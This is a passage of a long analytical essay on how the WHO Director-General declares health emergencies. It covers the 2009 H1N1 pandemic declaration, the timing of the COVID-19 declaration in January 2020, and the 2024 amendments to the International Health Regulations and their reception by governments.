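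The evidence is weaker on subtler kinds of influence. The reviewers emailed all 15 members of the Emergency Committee, but only eight replied, along with one adviser. None of them had noticed pressure from third parties, and none thought that WHO had declared phase 6 too early. However, an expert who has worked with a manufacturer for years may think well of its drug without being pressured, and neither emails nor minutes would reveal that. Fineberg's committee preferred a simpler explanation, which fits the known facts better than a plot does. It thought that public health officials would rather err on the side of safety, and that a decade of planning for H5N1 had led them to expect something lethal.

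### How many people died

By the end of August 2010 WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Critics emphasized how small this number was for a pandemic, but laboratories confirm only a minority of influenza deaths. Many patients are never tested, and others die of a bacterial infection or a chronic illness that influenza made worse. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* explains that confirmed deaths are also not comparable with the tolls of earlier pandemics, because researchers calculated those tolls from the rise in total deaths.

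Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues used a similar method for 2009 in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (2013). They compared death records from 20 countries with laboratory data on when influenza was circulating to estimate how many respiratory deaths the virus had caused in each. They then projected the results to the rest of the world, using indicators such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. They estimated between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, roughly seven to eleven times the confirmed count. This excludes deaths recorded under other causes. In the few countries where the team could measure those deaths with confidence, total deaths were 1.6 to 2.3 times the respiratory ones.

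By the same method, an ordinary influenza season caused 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths, so the critics were right that the pandemic was no worse than a normal year by number of deaths. But its victims were much younger. People under 65 accounted for 62% to 85% of the pandemic deaths, against 19% in ordinary seasons. The team's central estimates imply about 117,000 deaths in that age group in 2009, compared with around 40,000 in a typical season.

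The virus also killed relatively few people in much of Europe. Mexico and Argentina had about five respiratory deaths per 100,000 people, while France, Germany and Spain averaged 0.3. European legislators who saw little sign of a pandemic at home were judging it from one of the least affected places. The global figures are uncertain because the team had death records from only 20 countries, with about 35% of the world's population, and South Africa was the only African country among them. WHO also paid for the study. An earlier study that used a different method gave an overlapping range of about 106,000 to 396,000 respiratory deaths.

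### What Chan knew in June

The eventual death toll can't settle whether declaring phase 6 was reasonable. Fineberg's committee argued that critics should judge the decision only by what was known at the time, and gave two examples of alarming evidence. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. The US president's science advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, whose middle and upper figures proved about five times too high. Chan could not have relied on this scenario in June because it dates from 7 August, eight weeks after phase 6, but it shows how uncertain experts still were when governments were ordering vaccine.

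WHO's public statements are better evidence of what it believed. On 11 May it wrote that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people". When Chan announced the pandemic on 11 June, she called it moderate and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. These statements are hard to reconcile with the Assembly's claim that WHO vastly overrated the danger.

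Other statements were more alarming. On 29 April Chan had said that "all of humanity" was under threat during a pandemic. WHO also estimated that there would probably be two billion cases. Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on risk communication at Germany's Max Planck Institute, told Cohen and Carter that the estimate had no scientific basis and that the real failure was that "uncertainty was not communicated". His criticism was fair, since WHO had not defined "moderate" and the term was therefore of little use to health ministers.

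The April declaration is easier to defend. A new virus was spreading between people in two countries, and the definition of a PHEIC does not require a disease to be severe. By 27 April there were confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom. The June announcement also met the criteria for phase 6, which depended only on spread, but many people took the highest phase to mean the greatest danger.

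### The unused vaccine

In June 2010 a BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, reported that France and the United Kingdom were trying to get out of vaccine contracts and selling surplus doses, while Poland had declined to buy any vaccine. The investment bank JP Morgan put the drug companies' profits from the vaccines at $7 billion to $10 billion. That figure covers both used and unused doses, so it gives only a rough sense of the scale and does not measure the waste.

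Much of the vaccine surplus had causes other than the declaration. The first doses were ready in late September 2009, five months after the emergency began, and the public in some countries had lost interest by the time supplies were plentiful. Trials also showed that one dose was enough for most people, while planners had expected to need two. A government that had ordered two doses for everyone would have had about half of them left over even if the whole population had been vaccinated. According to Simonsen and colleagues, the vaccine also came too late to reduce deaths much in 2009, so WHO's defenders cannot credit it for that year's low toll.

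In April 2010, rich countries were disposing of excess vaccine while poorer ones reported that they still did not have enough, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Donors pledged 200 million doses, and WHO eventually delivered 78 million of them to 77 countries. The first donated doses became available only in late February 2010.

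Governments share the blame for the money they wasted. A health ministry that made a purchase depend on phase 6 agreed to buy on evidence of spread alone. It could have added a condition about severity or a right to reduce the order. WHO knew that some contracts worked this way but had no agreed measure of a pandemic's severity.

### Faults in the procedure

Even if both of Chan's decisions were right, WHO handled several steps badly. The most damaging was withholding the Emergency Committee's names for more than 15 months, a practice it has since dropped. Mackenzie defended the secrecy because he had seen during SARS how much pressure drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments could put on WHO's advisers. Of those who answered the reviewers' email, five favored disclosure and four opposed it. KEI's *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee* records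 that six of the 16 people on the list WHO published in August 2010, including the adviser, had declared interests. WHO said that none of these was serious enough to exclude anyone. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it while the Committee was at work, and critics had spent a year suspecting more serious conflicts.

Chan also bypassed most of the Committee on the move to phase 5. She had scheduled a full meeting for 29 April but instead held a call with the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. They agreed that the virus already met the criteria and that she should inform the other members before announcing the move. A full meeting would probably have reached the same result, but members who hear about a decision just before the public does have no real chance to object. Fineberg's committee said WHO should invite all members to take part in major deliberations.

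WHO did not call its advice "temporary recommendations" in its first two statements, although the term has legal consequences. The recommendations also seem to have lapsed. Those issued in late April were due to expire in late July, and the next renewal the reviewers list is dated 24 September. Even if the 11 June statement counted as a renewal, it would have expired on 11 September. Fineberg's committee nevertheless found that WHO had followed the rules for issuing the recommendations. The lapse did little harm, since the main advice was to keep borders open and watch for unusual illness, but the three-month limit is one of the few firm controls on the Director-General.

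After declaring phase 6, WHO stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic, just as it needed to explain that a pandemic could be moderate. The review committee called that decision "ill-advised". It also urged WHO to simplify the pandemic phases, find a way to measure severity and appoint an ethics officer. In 2011 the World Health Assembly urged member states to support all 15 of the committee's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

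The dispute may also have made WHO slower to declare the next emergency, though the evidence for this is thin. Fineberg's committee thought that several other events could have qualified as PHEICs, including cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia in 2010, and that WHO had set "a rather high threshold". It attributed this mainly to the work that a declaration involves. Chan still headed WHO in 2014, when it delayed for months before declaring Ebola an emergency. One explanation is that her staff worried about offending the affected countries, but critics had also accused her of inventing a pandemic, which gave her another reason to wait.

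## The COVID-19 declaration and the charge of delay

Critics accused WHO of acting too late on COVID-19, whereas after Chan's H1N1 declaration eleven years earlier they had accused it of raising a false alarm. Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, a month after WHO first heard of the outbreak and a week after his Emergency Committee had divided over whether it was one. Donald Trump, then in his first term as US president, accused WHO of favoring China, and the United States has since left the organization. Tedros probably should have declared the emergency a week earlier, though it is much harder to show that the delay made a difference.

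### From the first reports to the word "pandemic"

WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December 2019, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's chronology for *COVID-19* (2021). Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about media reports. A disease-alert website posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin in which Wuhan's health commission described 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin. None of the three was a notification from the Chinese government. WHO asked for information on 1 January and sent a formal request for verification on 3 January, and Chinese officials briefed it that day. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

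Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and Japan reported one on 16 January. On 20 January Chinese experts said on national television that the virus was passing between people and had infected health workers. Tedros convened the Committee two days later. The counts below are those that governments had reported by each date, according to the Panel and WHO.

| Date | Event | Reported cases |
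|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO hears of the outbreak | 27 in Wuhan |
| 3 January 2020 | Chinese officials brief WHO | 44 in China |
| 23 January | Tedros declines to declare an emergency | 557 in China, 9 elsewhere |
| 30 January | Tedros declares an emergency | 7,711 in China, 83 in 18 other countries |
| 4 February | Tedros briefs member states | 20,471 in China, 176 in 24 other countries |
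| 11 March | Tedros calls the outbreak a pandemic | More than 118,000 in 114 countries |

The Panel gives 98 cases outside China for 30 January, while WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) gives 83. The Panel's figure probably comes from a slightly later count.

"Pandemic" had no legal meaning in March 2020. The Regulations did not use the word, and the phases Chan had announced in 2009 applied only to influenza. Tedros used it because he was alarmed by the spread of the virus and by what he called "alarming levels of inaction" (WHO, 2020). He added that the word did not change WHO's assessment of the threat (PAHO, *WHO characterizes COVID-19 as a pandemic*, 2020). He ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (Klafki, 2024) cites a WHO estimate that the pandemic caused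 almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

### Why the experts divided

The Committee met by teleconference on 22 and 23 January. Its chair, Didier Houssin, explained the split at a press conference on the evening of the first meeting. According to Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020), a reporter from *Science* said that all the criteria seemed to have been met and asked what was giving the members pause. Houssin replied that they could not yet assess how severe the disease was or how easily it spread, and that China's information was "a little too unprecise". He also wanted to know the fatality rate, which looked much lower than in earlier coronavirus epidemics, according to Devex's *Novel coronavirus outbreak not yet a global health emergency*. Kazinform's *New virus outbreak from China not yet global concern* reports that after the second meeting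 he also cited the small number of cases abroad and China's own measures, including the lockdown of Wuhan.

These are sensible things to want to know about a new disease, but they fit the legal definition poorly. The definition does not mention severity and requires only a risk to other states, which the cases in Thailand and Japan had already demonstrated. The lockdown could equally have counted as evidence for an emergency, since governments rarely seal off a large city over a minor outbreak.

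The uncertainty about transmission was a better reason to hesitate. A virus that infects a patient's family and then dies out is far easier to contain than one that keeps spreading. On 22 January Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that WHO had seen no evidence of a third or later generation of cases. The next day Chinese officials reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan and second-generation cases outside it. According to WHO's statement on the two meetings, the committee members heard this, along with an early estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and did not change their advice.

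Some of the reluctance concerned the declaration itself rather than the outbreak. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because of the decision's "restrictive and binary nature", and the Committee suggested an intermediate level of alert. Scientific American's *WHO Declines to Declare Coronavirus Outbreak a Global Health Emergency* (2020) gives another official reason, that WHO had enough resources and did not need the extra authority. The Committee had reasoned in much the same way about Ebola in June 2019, and the same legal objection applies.

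Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies program, described the law inaccurately when a journalist asked what turns a local emergency into an international one. He named interference with travel and trade as one of three essential criteria, but it is not part of the definition. He also said that temporary recommendations would be "more binding" in international law, although the Regulations define them as non-binding. He was answering off the cuff, but a committee that thought it was about to trigger binding measures would naturally be more cautious.

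### Why Tedros did not declare alone

The Regulations left the final decision to Tedros. On 23 January he said, "I am not declaring a public health emergency of international concern today," and gave the Committee's division as the reason (The Star, *WHO says 'too early' to declare outbreak in China a global emergency*, 2020).

The committee's division is a weak reason for the delay, because a divided committee leaves a Director-General freer than a unanimous one. WHO has also described the result in two ways. Its archived timeline, WHO (2020), records that the members "could not reach a consensus". In a 2022 reply to the Lancet COVID-19 Commission, a group of experts that had criticized its timing, WHO wrote that the Committee had advised that the event was not an emergency. The same year, in discussing mpox, WHO maintained that a committee without a consensus had given no advice. On that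 view, Tedros had no advice against declaring in January 2020, and the delay was his own decision.

His other reasons can only be inferred. No Director-General had yet declared an emergency without the Committee's support, and he had accepted its advice against declaring one over Ebola once during the outbreak in the western DRC and three times during the later one in the east. He also needed China's permission to send experts to Wuhan. WHO's two statements on the January meetings do not give the Chinese government's view on whether there was an emergency, so it is unclear whether he would have had to overrule China as well as half of his experts. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response observed that the Director-General "nominally" has many of the necessary powers but finds them hard to use because global health is so political.

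On 28 January Tedros, accompanied by Ryan, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, according to United Nations in China's *WHO, China Leaders Discuss Next Steps in Battle against Coronavirus Outbreak*. Two days later he reconvened the Committee. Reported cases outside China had risen about ninefold in a week, and the virus had spread between people in three other countries. The members now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and he declared the emergency that day. In May 2026, when Ebola reached Kampala, he declared an emergency without waiting for a committee's advice.

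### What the two reviews found

In May 2020, the World Health Assembly asked for an impartial review. Tedros chose former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf to lead it. Their panel of 13 included Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese doctor who had advised his government on the outbreak. The panel was hardly independent of WHO and governments, but it criticized both. UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* quotes its conclusion that the time from the first reports to the declaration was "too long".

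The Panel found that the outbreak was "likely to have met the criteria" for an emergency by 22 January, when the Committee first met. Its reasoning is a little loose, since the criteria it lists just before are the four questions governments use to decide whether to notify WHO. The conclusion also holds under the definition of an emergency, because a new virus was spreading between people, travelers had carried it to several countries, and nobody doubted that the response might need coordinating.

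By that reading, the Committee's split accounts for only eight of the 30 days between WHO's first alert and the declaration. The other 22 days passed before the Committee first met. Tedros could have convened it in mid-January, once Thailand and Japan had confirmed cases, because the Regulations do not require proof of sustained transmission before a meeting. The Panel thought WHO should also have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. WHO had warned that such spread was possible, and the Panel called its early alerts "rapid and assiduous", but WHO waited until the balance of evidence pointed to such spread before going further.

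The Panel blamed the Regulations for much of this, calling them "a conservative instrument" that constrained rapid action. It wanted states to let WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. It also wanted the Director-General to declare emergencies on a precautionary basis for respiratory infections, using clear published criteria, and to tell countries the same day what to do. Precautionary declarations would produce more alarms like that of 2009, but this seems acceptable for a fast-spreading respiratory virus as long as the first measures are easy to reverse.

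A Review Committee that Tedros had convened to examine how the Regulations worked during the pandemic reported to the same Assembly in 2021 (WHO, 2021). It considered most of the Regulations sound, but found that many countries had applied them only in part or had knowingly ignored them. Klafki cites its finding that only a third of states had built the core public health capacities that the Regulations require, and its view that calling an event a pandemic is an important trigger for domestic action. That view is awkward for the legal design, because the word "pandemic", which served as the trigger in 2020, did not appear in the Regulations.

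### The charge of deference to China

According to BreakingNews.ie's *Timeline*, Trump halted US funding for WHO on 14 April 2020, accusing it of bias toward China and of failing in its duties, and China's foreign minister rebuked the United States in a call with Tedros four days later.

The case against WHO rests partly on its officials' public statements. On 22 January Tedros praised China for sharing the genetic sequence of the virus "immediately". According to the Panel's chronology, the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome on 2 January, and the first sequence was published on 11 January. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that on 14 January Chinese health officials used a closed conference call to warn of a major public health event, while WHO announced that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. WHO may well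 not have known about the call. But it repeated a reassuring message that came mainly from Chinese authorities, who had an interest in reassurance. At the end of the month the Committee was still praising China's "commitment to transparency".

WHO's defenders reply that it had no choice. It cannot enter a country without permission, and the Panel noted that WHO often has to negotiate at length for access. Its first team visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, and a larger joint mission followed from 16 to 24 February. If WHO had criticised China publicly in January, China might have refused both visits. Klafki attributes the late response both to China's slow reporting and to WHO's fear of causing panic.

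The dates do not fit the simple claim that Tedros delayed the declaration to protect China. The Committee had offered to meet again in about ten days, and Tedros called it back after seven. He declared the emergency two days after meeting Xi, although he could have waited longer and cited the experts if he had wanted to please Beijing. There is much stronger evidence that WHO flattered China than that China controlled the decision. The flattery still did harm, because it gave other governments more cause to doubt Tedros's judgment when he did raise the alarm. He might have kept China's cooperation with more neutral language.

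### Would a week have mattered?

Two modeling studies from 2020 are often cited to show how much difference a week can make. In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues simulated the epidemic using data on people's movements and estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its measures a week earlier. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman ran a similar simulation for American counties and found that acting a week earlier in March would have prevented roughly half of the deaths reported by early May.

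Both results follow from exponential growth. The estimate presented to the Committee on 23 January, that each patient infects between 1.4 and 2.5 others, allows a rough check. If a generation of infections takes about a week, acting a week earlier makes the epidemic between 29% and 60% smaller at any later date, as long as the same measures follow.

That condition matters because the models estimate the effect of earlier restrictions rather than of an earlier declaration. They assume that governments would have taken the same steps a week sooner, that people would have complied just as well, and that the measures would have worked equally well. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, the day after the Committee first met, so a declaration at that meeting could hardly have brought the lockdown forward. The American study concerns decisions that state and local officials took in mid-March, more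 than six weeks after the declaration.

An earlier declaration could have saved many lives only if governments had treated it as their signal to act, and few did. The Panel called February "a lost month". Most countries took concerted action only in March, after they had cases of their own, their hospitals were filling or Tedros had used the word "pandemic". The Panel thought that governments had underestimated the threat and that waiting seemed less costly than acting. Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic* reports that WHO's independent oversight committee also found in 2020 that states' responses to the declaration had varied, which raised doubts about how seriously they took it.

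The governments that moved early did not need the declaration either. Grépin and colleagues found that most WHO members had adopted some travel measure before 30 January. The next day, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China and declared its own public health emergency (for the dates, see Lawrence (2020), *COVID-19 and China*).

There is a case for an earlier declaration. Some health ministries may have needed one before they could order protective equipment or prepare laboratories, and an extra week would have helped them do so before prices rose. In early February Tedros was already warning of delays of four to six months in the supply of masks and protective suits. A declaration on 22 January would also have come a day before the Wuhan lockdown, and might have led governments to see the lockdown as a warning about their own cities. But these gains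 are small compared with the time lost in February. The most useful week to gain would have been earlier in January, between the first infections among health workers and the public confirmation on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. A Director-General could have shortened that wait only by telling governments more than China had admitted.

### The American withdrawal

Besides cutting funds, the Trump administration gave formal notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave WHO. A 1948 resolution of Congress requires a year's notice, and Joe Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day as president, in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump gave notice again by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, citing WHO's "mishandling" of the pandemic, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from the political influence of member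 states, and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

The order and the Panel raised overlapping concerns about WHO's independence, but their remedies would affect it in opposite ways. The Panel had warned that WHO's precarious funding threatened its independence, and proposed that members pay two-thirds of its core budget through fees and attach no conditions to the rest. The largest donor's departure leaves WHO more dependent on the remaining governments, including China. It also removes the Assembly member most inclined to question how the Director-General treats China.

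The other members took a different view of Tedros and reappointed him unopposed in May 2022, although both reviews had been public for a year. That vote covered his whole record, and no procedure required them to judge the decision of 23 January separately. A government that thinks an agency head has favored another state can complain in the Assembly, withhold money or leave, but the last two harm the agency more than its head.

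To protect the Director-General from political pressure, the Panel proposed a single seven-year term, so that nobody in the post would need governments' votes for reappointment. In January 2020 Tedros was halfway through his first term and eligible for a second. Member states have not adopted the proposal, so the next Director-General, who takes office in August 2027, will also be able to seek reappointment.

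## What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments began revising the Regulations in 2022, during the COVID-19 emergency. According to Berman and Sharma (2024), WHO's Executive Board urged member states that January to consider amendments. Over 100 States Parties then submitted or endorsed more than 300 proposals, and negotiators accepted a small fraction of them. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, recall that the talks were close to collapse when the Assembly adopted the result on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The amendments gave the Director-General a second level of alarm and a set of duties on medicines and vaccines. They left the power to declare an emergency, and most of the limits on it, unchanged.

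### A level above the PHEIC

The new level is the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC that a communicable disease causes and that meets four more criteria, all at once:

- The disease has, or is at high risk of having, wide geographical spread to and within several states.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
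- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action that involves whole governments and whole societies.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three criteria for a pandemic emergency. The fourth requires that coordinated international action already be needed, though a grave enough risk may create that need. The Director-General could therefore determine that there is a pandemic emergency while most hospitals were still coping.

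Nobody has defined "wide", "substantial" or "high risk". Amrei Müller and Silvia Behrendt, lawyers who criticize the amendments in Opinio Juris, point out that governments revised the decision instrument in Annex 2 without adding guidance on the higher level. The World Health Assembly did ask the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for both kinds of determination, in consultation with member states. The Director-General will therefore have a large part in deciding what the criteria mean, as well as applying them.

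The definition is still stricter than the 2009 test for phase 6, which Margaret Chan could meet by showing spread alone. Under the new criteria she would also have had to show at least a high risk of overloaded health systems and of serious disruption, which would have been hard to argue for a pandemic that WHO called moderate. COVID-19 might well have qualified on 30 January 2020, but the experts who had doubted a week earlier that it was even a PHEIC are unlikely to have recognized a pandemic any sooner.

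Article 12(4 bis) requires the Director-General, on determining a PHEIC, to "further determine" whether it is also a pandemic emergency, after considering the same five matters. In 2020, Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic almost six weeks after declaring a PHEIC. Today he would have to decide at once, as he did in May 2026, when he found that Ebola was not a pandemic emergency. The drawback is that governments may take a negative finding as reassurance. A health minister who wants to wait, as most governments did in February 2020, now has an official reason to do so until a pandemic emergency is declared.

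The higher level currently has almost no legal effect of its own, because the rules on sharing information, on health products and on temporary recommendations apply to every PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, expect that a pandemic emergency determination could have substantial consequences under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025. Under the treaty, participating manufacturers would allocate a target of 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests to WHO during a pandemic. Governments are still negotiating the annex that would govern this system and aim to finish it for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

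If the determination comes to control those supplies, drug companies and countries short of vaccine will have reason to lobby the Director-General, and critics will have reason to revive the suspicions of 2009.

### Duties on vaccines and medicines

Under Article 13(8), WHO must "facilitate, and work to remove barriers to" timely and equitable access to the health products that countries need in a PHEIC, such as vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment. The Director-General must assess what countries need and whether it is available and affordable, publish the assessments, and consider them when issuing recommendations. WHO must also use international schemes for sharing out products, or help set them up, and support countries that ask for help to expand production. When a state requests the technical file on a product, WHO must share it within 30 days if the manufacturer has consented.

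States owe much less than WHO, as they undertake to encourage companies in their territory to help and to disclose relevant terms of their own research contracts "as appropriate", within the limits of their laws and budgets. WHO therefore has the duty, while governments and companies hold the patents, money and factories. Habibi and her co-authors call the article a possible "poisoned chalice" for that reason.

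By one account, the first test went badly. Nithin Ramakrishnan and K. M. Gopakumar of the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, wrote on 31 August 2026 that WHO had published nothing on the availability of the products needed against Ebola, more than three months after the declaration. Donors could have learned from an assessment how many tests and protective suits Ituri lacked, though it could not have produced an approved vaccine. The article sets no deadline for publication, and in practice only other governments can press WHO to comply.

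### A committee without power over the Director-General

Article 54 bis sets up the States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the International Health Regulations, where governments can discuss the Regulations outside the crowded agenda of the annual Assembly. The committee is consultative and cannot review or reverse a determination. Phelan and Gostin describe it as "facilitative and non-punitive", and Habibi and her co-authors write that governments did not mean it to enforce compliance.

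The Assembly wanted the first meeting held within a year of the amendments' entry into force. Governments scheduled it for 31 August to 2 September 2026 in Geneva, less than three weeks before that deadline. The agenda was mostly organizational. The Committee was to adopt, by consensus, terms of reference for itself, an advisory subcommittee and a new financing body.

Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar objected that the draft terms covered what states must do but left out WHO's own performance, including its duties on health products. They also objected that the States Parties Committee's chair and vice-chair would pick the subcommittee's members from WHO's existing lists of experts, with help from WHO staff and without a vote by governments as a whole. That second objection is fair, since WHO staff would help choose the people who advise on rules that bind WHO.

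Even so, the Committee can gain some influence through discussion alone. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) treats the Committee's future decisions and recommendations as capable of affecting how the Regulations apply, so the Commission wanted the European Union to have an observer seat.

### What governments turned down

The Director-General still controls the Emergency Committee and makes the final decision. The wording of the PHEIC definition is unchanged, and both kinds of recommendation remain "non-binding advice".

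Governments considered bolder changes and dropped them:

- The United States proposed an intermediate alert for events that fall short of a PHEIC, much as the COVID-19 committee had suggested in January 2020.
- It also wanted WHO's regional directors to be able to declare regional emergencies, and a committee to monitor compliance. The States Parties Committee is a much milder version of that second idea.
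- Some proposals would have deleted "non-binding" from the definition of a recommendation and had states undertake to follow WHO's advice in an emergency.
- Developing countries asked for a new fund. They got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is supposed to find and mobilize money from elsewhere.
- The European Commission wanted the EU to be able to join the Regulations in its own right. Some EU members disagreed, so that proposal never reached WHO.

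Habibi and her co-authors attribute the modest result to politics, a short timetable and a choice of priorities. WHO can already warn governments without declaring an emergency, as it did on 5 January 2020, and an intermediate alert would have made it easier for a hesitant Director-General to stop short of declaring one. The argument for the alert was that it would have given a divided committee something to agree on in January 2020.

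The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had urged governments to let WHO publish outbreak information without approval and send in investigators at short notice, but the amendments granted neither power. They did change a few verbs, so that if a state declines WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states. This leaves a Director-General with less excuse for silence, but sharing is still not mandatory.

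### Bound unless they refuse

Amendments to the Regulations bind every State Party that does not object in time, according to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organization of developing countries. A government can reject the amendments or enter a reservation to particular provisions. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, will bind only countries that ratify it.

The periods for rejecting the amendments and for their entry into force ran from 19 September 2024, when WHO formally notified governments. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gave most governments until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had longer because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened these periods. Under the older periods, their deadline was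 19 March 2026, with entry into force on 19 September 2026.

The United States had proposed the shorter periods itself. It refused the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, with one day to spare.

*Update from the World Health Organization*, slides made after December 2025 by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, lists the amendments as in force for 184 of 197 States Parties. Nine others had kept the text as it stood after the 2022 changes: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. The remaining four were the states with the longer deadline. At least three of those four, including the Netherlands and Slovakia, have refused the amendments, although the EU's Council had invited all EU members to accept them.

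Some governments that refused the amendments said they only needed more time. *Baffling back-out*, an editorial in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, counted seven such refusals and five outright rejections (Argentina, Israel, Italy, New Zealand and the United States). The seven governments can withdraw their refusals once their parliaments or ministries have finished their procedures. New Zealand is hard to classify because its ministers gave different reasons. McLennan (2026), in *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, notes that the health and foreign ministers made the decision without asking the cabinet. The health minister then cited unfinished domestic procedures, while the foreign minister's party spoke of keeping health decisions in Wellington.

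As a result, three versions of the Regulations are in force at once. So far this matters little in an emergency, because the higher level of alarm has no separate effects.

### Wider powers, or the same ones?

The American government gave the broadest reasons for refusing. In a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department (HHS) claimed that WHO would gain the ability to "order global lockdowns" and travel restrictions. This is wrong, because the Director-General could not order such measures before 2024 and still cannot. The claim may stem partly from the widely circulated proposals on binding recommendations, which were rejected. Tedros replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and said that American negotiators had helped to write the amendments, according to HIFA's *US Rejection of International Rules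 on Health Threats is Based on ‘Inaccuracies’* (2025). The German Federal Ministry of Health also maintains, in *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, that recommendations stay non-binding and national sovereignty is unaffected.

Another American complaint has more merit. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a joint statement from HHS that the amendments did too little to protect WHO from political influence, above all from China. The amendments did do little about this, since a Director-General who wants to avoid offending a powerful government is as free to do so as Tedros was in January 2020.

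Müller and Behrendt make the more careful legal case. They argue that the amendments let the Director-General declare emergencies in more situations, on vague criteria that risk alone can satisfy, without requiring the disease to be severe. They are right that the criteria are vague, but the pandemic emergency level cannot widen the range of emergencies, because an event must be a PHEIC before it can be a pandemic emergency. The amendments do reach further in Annex 2. Governments must now assess clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, and an event may count as serious even with very few human cases. Governments presumably added this because it fits Wuhan in December 2019 rather well.

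The two lawyers also object that the Director-General can now recommend particular health products without safety criteria or protection against pressure from drug companies. The power is older than they suggest. WHO has recommended polio vaccination for travelers since 2014, and they themselves cite its advice on COVID-19 vaccines. On company pressure, part of the objection stands because the conflict-of-interest rules now in Article 48 do not cover WHO's own funding.

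The sovereignty objection is stronger against the duties the amendments place on states. A country that accepted them must designate a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, maintain or increase funding for that work as necessary, and build up capacities that include "addressing misinformation and disinformation". No article defines either term, and a government with little regard for free speech could cite the duty when it silences critics. These obligations are binding, but they apply in ordinary times and give the Director-General no extra power in a crisis.

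Neither camp is neutral. Gostin served on the committee that reviewed the proposed amendments and Phelan advised governments during the negotiations, while Müller and Behrendt also attack COVID-19 vaccination in their article.

### The four-month rule

The critics' procedural complaint is harder to dismiss. Article 55(2) requires the Director-General to send all States Parties the text of any proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly that will consider it. Müller and Behrendt say that the Assembly broke this rule, and the dates give their claim some support. Think Global Health, an online publication on health policy, reports that negotiators reached a tentative text on 18 May 2024, nine days before the Assembly opened. The final version is a conference paper dated 1 June, the day the Assembly adopted the amendments.

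WHO's defenders can answer that governments had the original proposals for far longer. States submitted them by the end of September 2022, and WHO's compilation dates from February 2023. They can argue that the four-month rule guarantees notice of which provisions may be amended and lets governments negotiate the wording afterward. If every compromise restarted the four months, no Assembly could adopt a text that delegates had revised during its session.

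The literal wording probably favors the critics, since a 2023 proposal and a 2024 compromise are different texts. The practical harm to governments was small because they could all join the negotiations, adopted the outcome by consensus, and then had at least ten months to refuse it. Parliaments, journalists and the public had no seat in the talks, so four months with the final text would have been of some use to them. A state that wanted a ruling would have to take its dispute with WHO to the Assembly, which adopted the amendments.

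In May 2027, some 20 months after the amended Regulations took effect, the Assembly must review how they are working. Delegates could use the session to press for a definition of "high risk" and to ask whether WHO ever published its assessment for Ebola.

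## How the IAEA Director General can seek a special inspection

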